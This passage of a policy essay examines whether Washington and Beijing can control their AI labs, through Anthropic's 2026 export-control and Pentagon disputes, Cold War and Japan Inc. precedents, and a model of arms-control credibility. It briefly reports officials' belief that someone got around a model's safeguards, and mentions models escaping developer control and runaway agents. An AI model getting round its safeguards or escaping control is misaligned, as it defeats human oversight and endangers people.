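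Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but obeyed it. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

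On June 26 the department let around 100 American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Although the president had disclaimed any system of compulsory licensing in June, by the end of that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Donald Clarke has said of Chinese law that a statute's wording matters little if officials can go beyond it without consequence, and his point seems relevant here too.

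National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The case is the best evidence so far that Washington can restrain a frontier lab, because Anthropic withdrew a product within hours even though it wanted to sell it and thought the government was mistaken. The government's letter also seems to have influenced a competitor. Altman said that month that OpenAI would first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved, because the government had asked it to.

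The episode is weaker evidence that Washington could enforce a limit on training, because the directive controlled who could use two finished models. Anthropic's American staff could apparently go on using them and training their successors, although losing its foreign researchers' help would have hurt the company. No court has decided whether export controls can lawfully restrict access to a model this way. Anthropic chose to negotiate, perhaps because it was preparing to sell shares and was already suing the Pentagon. A lab that expected to lose its whole business might have sued instead.

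### What refusal and cooperation prove

Earlier disputes about Chinese labs usually lacked evidence that the state had given a lab an instruction the lab would have preferred to disobey. The Pentagon publicly gave Anthropic such an instruction, and Anthropic disobeyed it, which rules out calling the company a state agent. A contributor to a Taiwanese stock-market forum, quoted by ChinaTalk, asked whether DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng would dare to tell the PLA what it could and could not do with his model. The question is rhetorical, but nobody has yet reported a Chinese case like Anthropic's.

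Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that an American company can sometimes get a judge to overrule the Pentagon, but the second designation remained in force, so contractors still couldn't use Claude in their defence work. Anthropic could also afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, while a smaller company that depended on military contracts might well have given in.

By May, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all signed major AI agreements with the Pentagon. Chinese commentators can reasonably say that these companies had seen what happened to one that refused. But some of the companies had been moving towards military work for years. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. The agreements are therefore only modest evidence that the Pentagon's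 threats worked. A company that had objected to the terms before the ultimatum and accepted them afterwards would be better evidence.

OpenAI's agreement also concedes less to the Pentagon than it appears to. Broadband Breakfast reports that in July the company published principles under which its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble those it punished Anthropic for. How strong these limits are depends on how the contracts define such weapons and who decides whether a use breaks the rules. Lin's finding that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of Anthropic could explain the difference in treatment, as could the appeals court's concern that Anthropic might use Claude's design to overrule its customer.

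Anthropic complied the same day when the Commerce Department restrained it, but nine months after the Pentagon tried to direct the company, it was still refusing. These disputes count against the idea that Washington can make labs serve the military but cannot hold them back, although two cases are too few for a general rule and the penalties differed. Breaking export controls can be a crime, whereas Anthropic lost federal contracts and the use of Claude in other companies' defence work for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

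### Holding both Chinese views at once

The view that American labs are beyond the government's control may be compatible with the view that they are its instruments, since the labs and the government could cooperate voluntarily because both benefit. The labs would get contracts, light regulation and protection from foreign competitors, and the government would get technology for its military and intelligence agencies.

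China's Commerce Ministry combined the views in September when it rejected the American advisory on distillation. According to The National Law Review, the ministry complained that security agencies were intervening for private commercial interests, and it accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. It thus described a state that both serves its companies and benefits from their dominance, which is consistent with Lenin's account of monopoly capital.

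The two views can also apply to different decisions. Washington might have strong control over what its labs do for the NSA but weak control over how fast they develop new models. PRISM and the White House accord would fit that account, but the suspension of Fable 5 fits it badly. A defender of this account could reply that officials acted only because they saw a threat to American security, and that they would not restrain a lab for the sake of an agreement with China. That reply would concern Washington's willingness to restrain labs rather than its ability to do so.

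Different people may hold the two views. Li Yang was writing about investors and regulation, whereas Wu Xinbo was asked about Mythos and national security. An American who reads both and concludes that Beijing changes its story whenever convenient may be making the mistake Jervis described, treating many Chinese authors as one coordinated speaker. It is more reasonable to treat official statements as coordinated, because ministries and state media answer to the same party leadership.

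The two views lead to opposite predictions when the government and a lab want different things. If capital is in charge, Washington should give way when restraint becomes expensive, but if the labs are instruments of the state, the labs should give way. Anthropic's refusal to change its terms fits the first view better, although the Pentagon did not back down either. Anthropic's obedience over Fable 5 fits the second. An analyst who switches between the views after each event can explain both outcomes, but would not have predicted them.

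The two views also lead to different conclusions if a lab trains a model that Washington had promised to prevent. A Chinese analyst who thinks capital is in charge would conclude that Washington had been unable to keep its promise, and might ask it for stronger laws. One who thinks the labs serve the state would assume that the government had secretly approved the training, and would expect new laws to change nothing. An American official trying to reassure both analysts would have to show that Washington can stop a lab and that it had not approved this training.

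## Earlier judgements of rivals' firms in Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States

Outsiders cannot yet read the internal records of DeepSeek, Anthropic or the officials who deal with them, but historians have had decades to check what American and Soviet analysts wrote about rival countries' industries. Those analysts also wanted to know whether a firm or ministry that served national goals was following orders. In several cases, interviews and archives have since shown who made the decisions.

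### "Japan Inc."

In the 1970s and 1980s many Americans pictured the Japanese economy as a single business, with the government as head office and the big manufacturers as its divisions. It is unclear who coined the name "Japan Inc." The Japan Economic Journal's *'Japan Unincorporated' actually is better name* credits a journalist on an American magazine in the early 1970s, and Time did use the phrase in a headline in May 1971. American officials took the idea seriously. Dawson (1971) examined it in *The Relationship Between Government and Business in Japan*, a case study for a government seminar in foreign policy, and the Commerce Department published its own study a year later.

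Carpenter (2015) describes "Japan Inc." in the introduction to *Japan Inc. on the Brink* as Western business shorthand for the close ties between Japanese industry and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Some Americans used the phrase as an accusation, but others admired those ties. Vogel (1979) wrote in *Japan as Number One* that Japan owed its success less to traditional virtues than to organization, policy and "conscious planning".

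Specialists doubted early on that Japanese government and business formed a single entity. The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books* (1982) cites Edwin Reischauer, a former American ambassador to Tokyo, on their close cooperation, but calls the single-entity claim exaggerated. There was reason to doubt the claim even while journalists were popularizing it, because Japanese textile makers were resisting the export limits that Prime Minister Sato had promised President Nixon.

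### What MITI could make companies do

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the strongest scholarly case for the importance of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975. Johnson called Japan a "developmental state", in which a small, able bureaucracy set economic goals and worked through private companies instead of replacing them. For much of the post-war period, MITI decided which companies could obtain foreign currency, import materials or license foreign technology. It could also issue "administrative guidance", advice that had no legal force but was backed by these powers.

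Johnson illustrates this leverage with the case of Sumitomo Metals, which refused when MITI told steelmakers to cut production during a slump in 1965. The ministry threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal to the amount it would need for its assigned output, and Sumitomo soon gave way. MITI had used its power over imports, which had nothing to do with steel quotas, to restrain a private company that had openly objected.

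MITI didn't always get its way. In the early 1960s it drafted a law to help it merge carmakers and keep out new ones. Honda, then a motorcycle company, hurried its first cars and trucks to market before the law could pass, but the law never passed. In 1969 Mitsubishi again upset the ministry's plans for the industry by agreeing to a joint venture with Chrysler.

Richard Samuels, another political scientist, explained this mixture of obedience and defiance in *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987), a study of coal, oil and electric power. Under what he called "reciprocal consent", companies accept the state's jurisdiction over a market, and in return the state lets them keep control of it. Samuels found that energy companies welcomed subsidies and tolerated regulation but repeatedly fought off state ownership. An outsider who looked only at the ministry's wide jurisdiction would therefore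 have overestimated its control over the companies.

Johnson and Samuels disagree less than it may seem, because MITI's leverage differed between firms and changed over time. Sumitomo needed MITI's permission to import coal, whereas Honda could start making cars without anyone's permission. As Japan relaxed its trade controls in the 1960s, the ministry lost much of its power to make firms follow its guidance. An American who still held a 1960 view of MITI in 1985 would have overestimated that power.

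### Where the state's support went

The idea of Japan Inc. also implied that officials identified the industries of the future and gave them the most help. Beason and Weinstein tested this on 13 sectors over 35 years in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; final version 1996). They measured support through state development bank loans, subsidies, protection from imports and tax relief. If officials had been choosing the industries of the future, support should have gone mainly to sectors that grew fast or whose costs fell as they expanded.

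Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of support went to sectors with slow growth and decreasing returns to scale, where output rose proportionally less than the resources used. Electrical machinery grew fastest, at about 12 per cent a year, but ranked in the lower half for all four kinds of support. Mining grew by less than 4 per cent a year but ranked at or near the top for loans and subsidies. Beason and Weinstein found no evidence that the support had raised productivity.

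Other economists have raised fair objections. Thirteen sectors are too few to capture policies that often targeted a single product, so generous help for computers could be hidden in the total for electrical machinery. MITI also allocated foreign currency until the early 1960s, which the four measures don't capture well. Productivity in the supported sectors might also have been even lower without the help.

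Even if the result is right, it concerns what officials supported, not whether companies obeyed them. But it does make it hard to believe the version of Japan Inc. in which planners directed the nation's money according to a single strategy for growth. A good deal of that money seems to have gone to struggling industries with political allies, as happens in many countries.

### The Fifth Generation computer

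In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Most AI researchers then hoped to write down human knowledge as facts and rules from which a machine could draw conclusions. The ministry planned to run many processors in parallel on programs written in formal logic, and set a target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. It hoped the machines would eventually understand ordinary language and pictures. Its new institute in Tokyo borrowed young researchers from the country's main computer makers.

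The plan alarmed many Americans. In a widely read 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence and advanced hardware over ten years. American companies had already formed a research consortium, MCC, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. Shortly after the DARPA programme began, Carl Miller reported almost unanimous agreement that national security required the United States to remain dominant in the field. What had happened in other industries made him worry about the outcome, but he thought the Japanese might have helped the world by drawing attention to computer research.

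MITI's project produced working machines but almost no sales. Japan's IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models, the largest with 512 processors. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff as around 100 young engineers. By the end, ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap that few customers had reason to buy a specialized logic machine. According to Watkins, drawing on a June 1992 New York Times report, Japanese executives still thought the project worthwhile because it had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. That number presumably includes company staff outside the institute.

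Americans were right that MITI had organized the project, but wrong about what the ministry could achieve by organizing it, and probably also about how committed the companies were. The computer makers lent researchers but would not share the cost of such a speculative venture, so the ministry paid for all of it. The companies also showed little interest in selling the result.

The Pentagon spent more than twice as much as MITI had. DARPA didn't achieve machine intelligence either, but the money helped fund progress in parallel computing and speech recognition. So a mistaken fear of Japan may have helped American research more than it harmed it.

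### Relying on MITI's power

Belief in MITI's power also affected what Washington thought it could get from a Japanese promise. In September 1986 the two governments signed a semiconductor agreement in which Japan promised to stop its chipmakers from selling below cost in the United States and other countries. In a confidential side letter, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win about 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years.

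MITI pressed Japanese companies to make fewer chips, but their cheap chips kept reaching other Asian countries, partly through independent traders. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million of Japanese electronics. Foreign companies did not reach the 20 per cent share until the end of 1992.

Anyone who believed in Japan Inc. had to see the continued sales as MITI's choice. Anyone who accepted Samuels's view would have expected the agreement to run into trouble, because it required the ministry to dictate prices and purchases to companies that had never given it that kind of control. American negotiators may have known that MITI's control was limited and seen the tariffs as a way to make it try harder, so the tariffs don't prove that they misunderstood this.

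### How Soviet analysts saw American arms makers

In 1961 President Eisenhower warned Americans about the influence of a "military-industrial complex", a large military establishment combined with a large arms industry. By then, Soviet theorists had been arguing for years about the broader question of whether big business ruled the American state. *Soviet Perceptions of the United States* (Schwartz, 1980) traces that argument through Soviet specialists' writings, mainly from 1970 to 1976.

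Under Stalin, the official Soviet view was that a small group of Wall Street financiers controlled the US government. Party theorists called the system "state-monopoly capitalism" and insisted that the state was the junior partner. The economist Evgenii Varga challenged this view after the Second World War. He pointed out that Western governments had forced individual companies to put the war effort before their own interests, and argued that the state could act for the capitalist class as a whole against some of its members. Militants in the party denounced him.

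Varga's view returned after Stalin's death, particularly at the Institute of the USA and Canada, which opened in Moscow in 1967 under Georgi Arbatov. In 1974, N. D. Turkatenko, an editor of its journal, described the American state as a coordinator of the "streams of influence" that came from rival corporations. Soviet writers often cited how President Kennedy had made the steel companies withdraw a price rise. Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, emphasized that Kennedy had also rejected his generals' demands to attack Cuba during the missile crisis.

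The institute's writers thought worse of the Pentagon. One of them, Kulagin, suggested that such a large organization could overpower the people who worked in it, as if it had become an independent force. Genrikh Trofimenko thought "military-industrial complex" too narrow a term, because scientists, journalists and union leaders also lived off the Cold War. But they knew that the complex was divided. According to one of them, during arms talks with Moscow the American air force suggested limiting the army's missile defences, the navy suggested limiting land-based missiles and bombers, and the army suggested limiting all strategic offensive weapons but not its own missile defences.

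Soviet specialists on the United States understood American politics better than the official theory allowed. Arms companies lobbied hard and often successfully, but presidents sometimes overruled them, as Carter did in 1977 when he cancelled the B-1 bomber. The specialists' worst mistake was to think that Congress had little influence on foreign policy. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as those of most other countries. Congress then passed the Jackson amendment, which made the lower tariffs depend on freer emigration from the Soviet Union, and Moscow cancelled the agreement in January 1975.

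This was involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, and Schwartz counts it as a surprise Soviet analysts could not have avoided without better information. They had learned not to treat American capital as a single actor, but they still expected too much of the president. Many also explained Watergate as a plot by Nixon's enemies, since nothing in Soviet experience suggested that a legislature or a court would remove a leader for breaking the law.

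It is uncertain how far any of this influenced Soviet policy. A declassified CIA study credited Arbatov with direct access to the Soviet leaders. But Schwartz warns that the original ideas were rare in a mass of orthodox writing. The older view also remained in print for other readers, as in the title of Novosti Press Agency's *An Alliance of the Monopolies and the Military* (1973). The Heritage Foundation's *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."* claimed that the institute existed to serve Soviet intelligence and spread disinformation. If so, some of the institute's moderate articles may have been meant for American readers.

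### How American analysts saw Soviet arms makers

The Soviet state owned every arms factory, appointed every manager and had party members throughout the industry. By the measures researchers now apply to Chinese companies, its control was complete, and many Americans assumed that it was. *The Soviet Military Industrial Complex (MIC) and Arms Control Talks*, an army essay by Colonel William Schneider, described the whole Soviet Union as a military-industrial complex run like a military organization. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside critics the CIA had invited to review its estimates, treated the growth of Soviet forces as a deliberate pursuit of military superiority.

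Some scholars questioned how well the Communist Party controlled the Soviet military-industrial complex. Vernon Aspaturian, in an article in the Journal of International Affairs' *The Military-Industrial Complex*, asked whether it existed at all. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973) described a Soviet alliance of officers, factory managers and party officials who, like their American counterparts, benefited from continued conflict.

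The best evidence comes from a Pentagon study completed in 1995, for which the contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials and compared their accounts with American assessments. After the study's release, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The study's analysts concluded that Americans had underestimated the "decisive influence" of the Soviet defence industry and therefore exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. Americans had treated the number of missiles as a sign of the leadership's intentions, but many were built because the defence industry wanted to build them.

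According to the interviews, the Soviet arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for and some that they did not want. Rival design bureaus built different missiles for the same task. When some officials proposed cuts, industrialists objected that the cuts would cause unemployment. Brezhnev was seriously ill from the mid-1970s and left many decisions to others. When Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career in the arms industry, became defence minister in 1976, General Makhmut Gareev felt that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

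An earlier episode shows that the leadership had trouble even when Brezhnev was well. In 1969 two design bureaus, each with powerful supporters, fought over which would build the next generation of missiles. Brezhnev called the rivals together near Yalta, and the leadership approved both designs. An American analyst who later counted two new missiles could easily have concluded that the Soviets were planning for superiority, when their leaders had failed to choose between the designs.

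There are good reasons to treat the interviews with caution. Retired generals had an interest in blaming industrialists for an arms race that helped to ruin their country. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry had determined the size of Soviet forces. The CIA also reported in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, the year Ustinov took over the ministry. If industry had been all-powerful, purchases would presumably have risen each year, although they were already very high.

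Two other kinds of research support parts of BDM's conclusion. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis by the BDM study's director, compared declassified American intelligence estimates with Soviet testimony. In 2008 the physicist Pavel Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, to show that Soviet missiles had been less accurate than the Americans believed. Podvig also found no sign that the build-up of the 1970s had been designed for a successful first strike. Kataev's papers are more reliable than memories for establishing what the missiles could do, but less helpful for establishing who wanted them.

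It is hard to say how much harm the American error did. Fear of Soviet intentions helped to justify higher military spending in the late 1970s and 1980s, but the United States would have had to deter the use of Soviet missiles regardless of who had wanted them. The error probably did more harm to arms control. A negotiator who thought that every Soviet missile reflected the leaders' intentions would have missed the possibility that some leaders would have welcomed an agreement as a way to restrain their own industry.

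### Biopreparat

The suspicious view was right about biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in November 1969, and in April 1972 Washington, Moscow and other governments signed a convention banning such weapons. At American and Soviet insistence, it included no on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme only months before the signing.

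Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's real task was managing a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to create new disease agents through genetic engineering. Leitenberg says Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight of the factories could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the programme's staff at 65,000.

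American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention long before they could prove it. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Washington suspected the laboratory, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some respected American scientists found plausible. Even the officials who suspected a violation knew little about Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. American intelligence had underestimated how far the Soviet state was using Biopreparat.

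The programme also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to stop its organizations. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew about the programme and lied to the Americans and British. But he also writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, whose political position was then at its weakest. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and promised to end it, apparently expecting a decree to be enough. The officers who had run it stayed in their posts, and the Americans and British concluded that work was still going on that September. The original violation was deliberate, but it is much less clear that by 1992 the president could have stopped the work by giving an order.

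Soviet officials also misjudged the United States. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons since 1965, and until mid-1971 a double agent told the Soviets that the biological programme was secretly continuing. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews that it had not affected the Soviet decision to break the Biological Weapons Convention. Both statements could be true, since the leadership might have decided to cheat for other reasons and then made more anthrax because it believed the American programme was continuing.

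### Comparing the cases

| Who judged whom | What analysts believed | What later evidence showed | What the error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on Japanese companies | MITI ran them like divisions of one business | They bargained, usually complied and sometimes refused | Too much reliance on MITI's promises about chips |
| Americans on the Fifth Generation | The state could organize a takeover of computing | The machines worked, but companies did not want to sell them | Part of a $1 billion programme, some of it well spent |
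| Soviet analysts on American arms makers | Orthodox writers thought that business ruled the state; the institute's writers thought that a president could overrule it | Presidents could overrule companies, but Congress could overrule presidents | Surprise at the failure of the trade agreement |
| Americans on Soviet arms makers | The leadership planned the build-up | Industry was behind much of it, according to former officials | Exaggerated Soviet aims and perhaps missed chances for arms control |
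| Americans on Soviet biology | Moscow might be breaking the convention | It was, on a larger scale than they knew | Some 15 years without effective pressure on Biopreparat |
| Soviet officials on American biology | Washington was secretly continuing its programme | It had ended the programme in 1969 | Possibly a larger Soviet stock of anthrax |

In most of these cases the analysts saw more central direction than there was, as Jervis's hypothesis would predict. But six judgements about three countries are too few to show how often such errors happen. Historians write about surprises, so a correct assessment of a foreign company is unlikely to become a famous case. Some of the judgements are also related, because Americans who believed in Japan Inc. were more likely to fear the Fifth Generation. Discounting every suspicion by a fixed amount would not work, because a discount that improved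 the estimate of MITI's power would have made the estimate of Biopreparat worse.

Each case also differs from today's AI companies in ways that affect the comparison. Japan was an American ally with competitive elections and independent courts, and a company that defied MITI could lose its import licences but did not endanger its founder's freedom. Chinese labs face greater risks, so Honda's success is weak evidence of DeepSeek's chances. The failure of the Fifth Generation also does not suggest that Chinese labs will fail, since they already have many users and did not begin as a ministry's project.

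The Soviet case shows that a state can fully own its firms and still control them poorly, but it gives no reason to think that Beijing's control is equally poor. Soviet arms factories sold only to the state and had no foreign competitors for its orders, whereas a Chinese lab can earn money from the public and may lose that income if it serves the state too openly. The Soviet leadership was also unusually weak in Brezhnev's last years, while Xi's government has broken up companies much richer than any AI lab, or halted their plans.

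American arms makers depended on the Pentagon for most of their military sales, and few would have turned down a contract over how it used their weapons. Anthropic, which had plenty of other customers, did turn one down over how the Pentagon would use its AI. Soviet theories about arms makers may therefore fit AI companies badly, even where they were right about the 1960s.

The Soviet state created Biopreparat partly as a cover, while private founders started most of the leading Chinese labs and sell their models openly. Biopreparat is therefore a poor comparison for a whole lab, but a better one for a secret project inside a lab, because its real vaccine work did not prevent it from developing weapons. The scale of the weapons work became known only when a defector revealed it, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and BDM's interviewees explained the missile programmes only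 after the Soviet Union had begun to collapse. A government judging whether a rival's lab had broken a limit on training would need an answer within months.

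## Why control makes a promise more credible and a firm more threatening

Tokyo could not keep its promise because MITI had too little control over Japan's chipmakers. The Soviet leadership controlled Biopreparat well enough to break its own promise. Both weak and strong government control over organizations can therefore give a rival reason to worry.

AI labs raise the same problem. If Beijing could stop any Chinese lab at will, Washington could expect the labs to respect a limit that Beijing sincerely accepted. But the same control would let Beijing order a lab to train a forbidden model in secret or to adapt a permitted one for the PLA. This can be called the credibility–threat dilemma: visible state control makes a promise of restraint easier to believe, but it also makes the firms look more dangerous.

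The dilemma arises because a government that can make its firms comply with a promise can also make them help break it. Which it does depends on what it wants, so the more control a rival thinks the government has, the more the rival's fears depend on what it thinks the government intends. If a government had no control, its intentions would hardly matter, because the firms would do as they liked.

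### A worked example

A small model makes the condition exact. It is only an illustration, it does not come from the scholarly literature, and its numbers are invented. Let c be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that a government controls its firms, and h the probability that this government means to cheat. Let v be the probability that firms would hold back voluntarily if nobody controlled them. S is the harm to the rival if the state directs its firms to cheat, and F is the harm if the firms ignore the agreement for commercial reasons. The rival's expected loss is then:

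c·h·S + (1 − c)(1 − v)·F

The first part is the danger that a government with control will abuse it, and the second is the danger of involuntary defection. As perceived control, c, rises, the first part grows in proportion to h·S and the second shrinks in proportion to (1 − v)·F. More perceived control therefore reassures the rival only if h·S is less than (1 − v)·F.

If S is 10, F is 4 and v is 0.25, then (1 − v)·F is 3, and the two dangers balance when h is 0.3.

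| Chance that the government means to cheat (h) | Expected loss if c is 0.3 | Expected loss if c is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Two American officials could agree on how much control Beijing has and still react in opposite ways to news that Beijing had forced a lab to cancel a release. The official who puts the chance that Beijing will cheat at 0.2 would feel safer, and the one who puts it at 0.5 would feel less safe. More evidence about control would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about Beijing's intentions.

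The balance also depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the worry is military advantage, a state-directed model is probably much more harmful than one a company trains for profit, so S is far larger than F. If the worry is a model that escapes its developer's control, the harm may be about the same whoever trained it. If S equals F and v is still 0.25, control reassures the rival unless the rival puts the chance of cheating above 0.75. Governments should therefore find it easier to welcome each other's control over labs when negotiating about accidents than about weapons.

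A rival's opinion of the firms also matters. If the labs seemed likely to slow down on their own, so that v was 0.75, the balance would fall to h = 0.1. State control would then add little to the promise's credibility, and even a rival only mildly suspicious of the government would find that control alarming.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, only a government that controls its firms can use them to cheat. In practice, a government without that control needs only one willing lab, and Anthropic reportedly sent engineers to the NSA soon after refusing the Pentagon's terms. If there is an even chance that some lab would willingly help such a government cheat, and we count only the larger harm when both occur, the balance rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. Strong control looks less alarming by comparison, because weak control no longer offers much protection from the state.

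The model also treats control and intentions as separate, although a rival will ask why a government has tightened control. If c rose from 0.3 to 0.9 and h stayed at 0.2, the expected loss would fall from 2.7 to 2.1. If the tightening also persuaded the rival that h had doubled to 0.4, the loss would instead rise to 3.9.

Some threats don't break any agreement. For example, a lab could help the army find weaknesses in foreign networks while its government kept every promise about the size of training runs. The model also leaves out detection, punishment, and the rival's reaction. An alarmed government may speed up its own labs, which gives the other side a reason to abandon the agreement.

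Nobody can measure h or S for Washington or Beijing, so officials cannot use the formula to decide whether to sign an agreement. It is useful for working out which beliefs would have to change before more control became reassuring.

### What inspectors would need to see

If a rival could check what the labs were doing, it would rely less on guesses about intentions. But inspection creates a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control, because it has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In an online appendix, they find that the main results of their formal model still hold when both sides may arm.

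In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first factor is distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. The second factor is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspectors likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

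Arms limits can be easier to agree on when military and civilian technology become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted inspectors at both missile and space-launch sites, because the two kinds of rocket used the same boosters and facilities. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections in the SALT talks, which produced limits on missiles.

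Space technology, by contrast, was hard to bring under arms control. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by revealing information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

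They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. They rated 23 cases as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. They included every technology they could identify, which is better than choosing convenient examples, but the ratings rest on their own judgement. They also counted motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, although their summary of results mentions no attempt to negotiate limits on them. If nobody sought an agreement, its absence is weak evidence that the technology prevented one.

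Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and those workings could reveal a great deal about other military systems and commercial products. This is a difficulty for the international arrangement suggested by OpenAI's Chris Lehane and welcomed by Triolo, which would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and might include China. States accepted the agency's intrusive inspections partly because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either. Inspectors at a leading AI lab might learn about the plans of many customers.

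An agreement could avoid part of the problem by limiting every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to establish how large a run was, but not whether it was military. The limit would also sacrifice civilian benefits, which governments are reluctant to give up. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead, such as how states use a technology, but they accept that a government could then respond only after the damage had happened. The government would also still have to work out whether officials, a company or a runaway agent was responsible.

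Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that government control over companies has mixed effects on inspection, though they do not study how far that control extends. A government with little power over its labs may be unable to make them admit foreign inspectors. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, and AI labs would probably do the same. A government with more control could make its labs admit inspectors, but those labs might contain more state secrets. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic could learn something about the NSA's use of Mythos, which would give Washington a strong reason to keep them out.

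### Kot's account of distinguishability

Kot argues that technology alone cannot explain which countries a government fears. Washington worries far less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, although the chips have the same military uses. Kot therefore also considers features of the company, such as military contracts and golden shares, and of the country, namely state-business relations and the mixing of civilian and military industry.

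Kot therefore hypothesizes that American controls on technology exports will become stricter as Americans perceive more integration between China's civilian and military industries, and also as they perceive Chinese business as more subordinate to the state. Kot uses the strictness of the controls to measure how threatened Washington feels, and tests both hypotheses by process tracing, or following a sequence of events to see how one led to another. Kot relies mainly on English-language sources, including policy documents, histories and the US government's reasons for putting foreign organizations on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Kot classified those reasons with help from a language model.

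Kot's theory explains why state control makes a firm seem more threatening. If private firms are subordinate to the state, outsiders fear that officials will divert the firms' technology to the army, and even a peaceful government finds it hard to prove its intentions. But Kot doesn't consider that the same subordination could make a promise of restraint easier to enforce. According to Kot, former Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that "In China, there's really no distinction between private companies and the state." If that were literally true, Beijing could guarantee that its companies would respect any limit it accepted. Kot says this perception has instead encouraged broad restrictions on Chinese firms.

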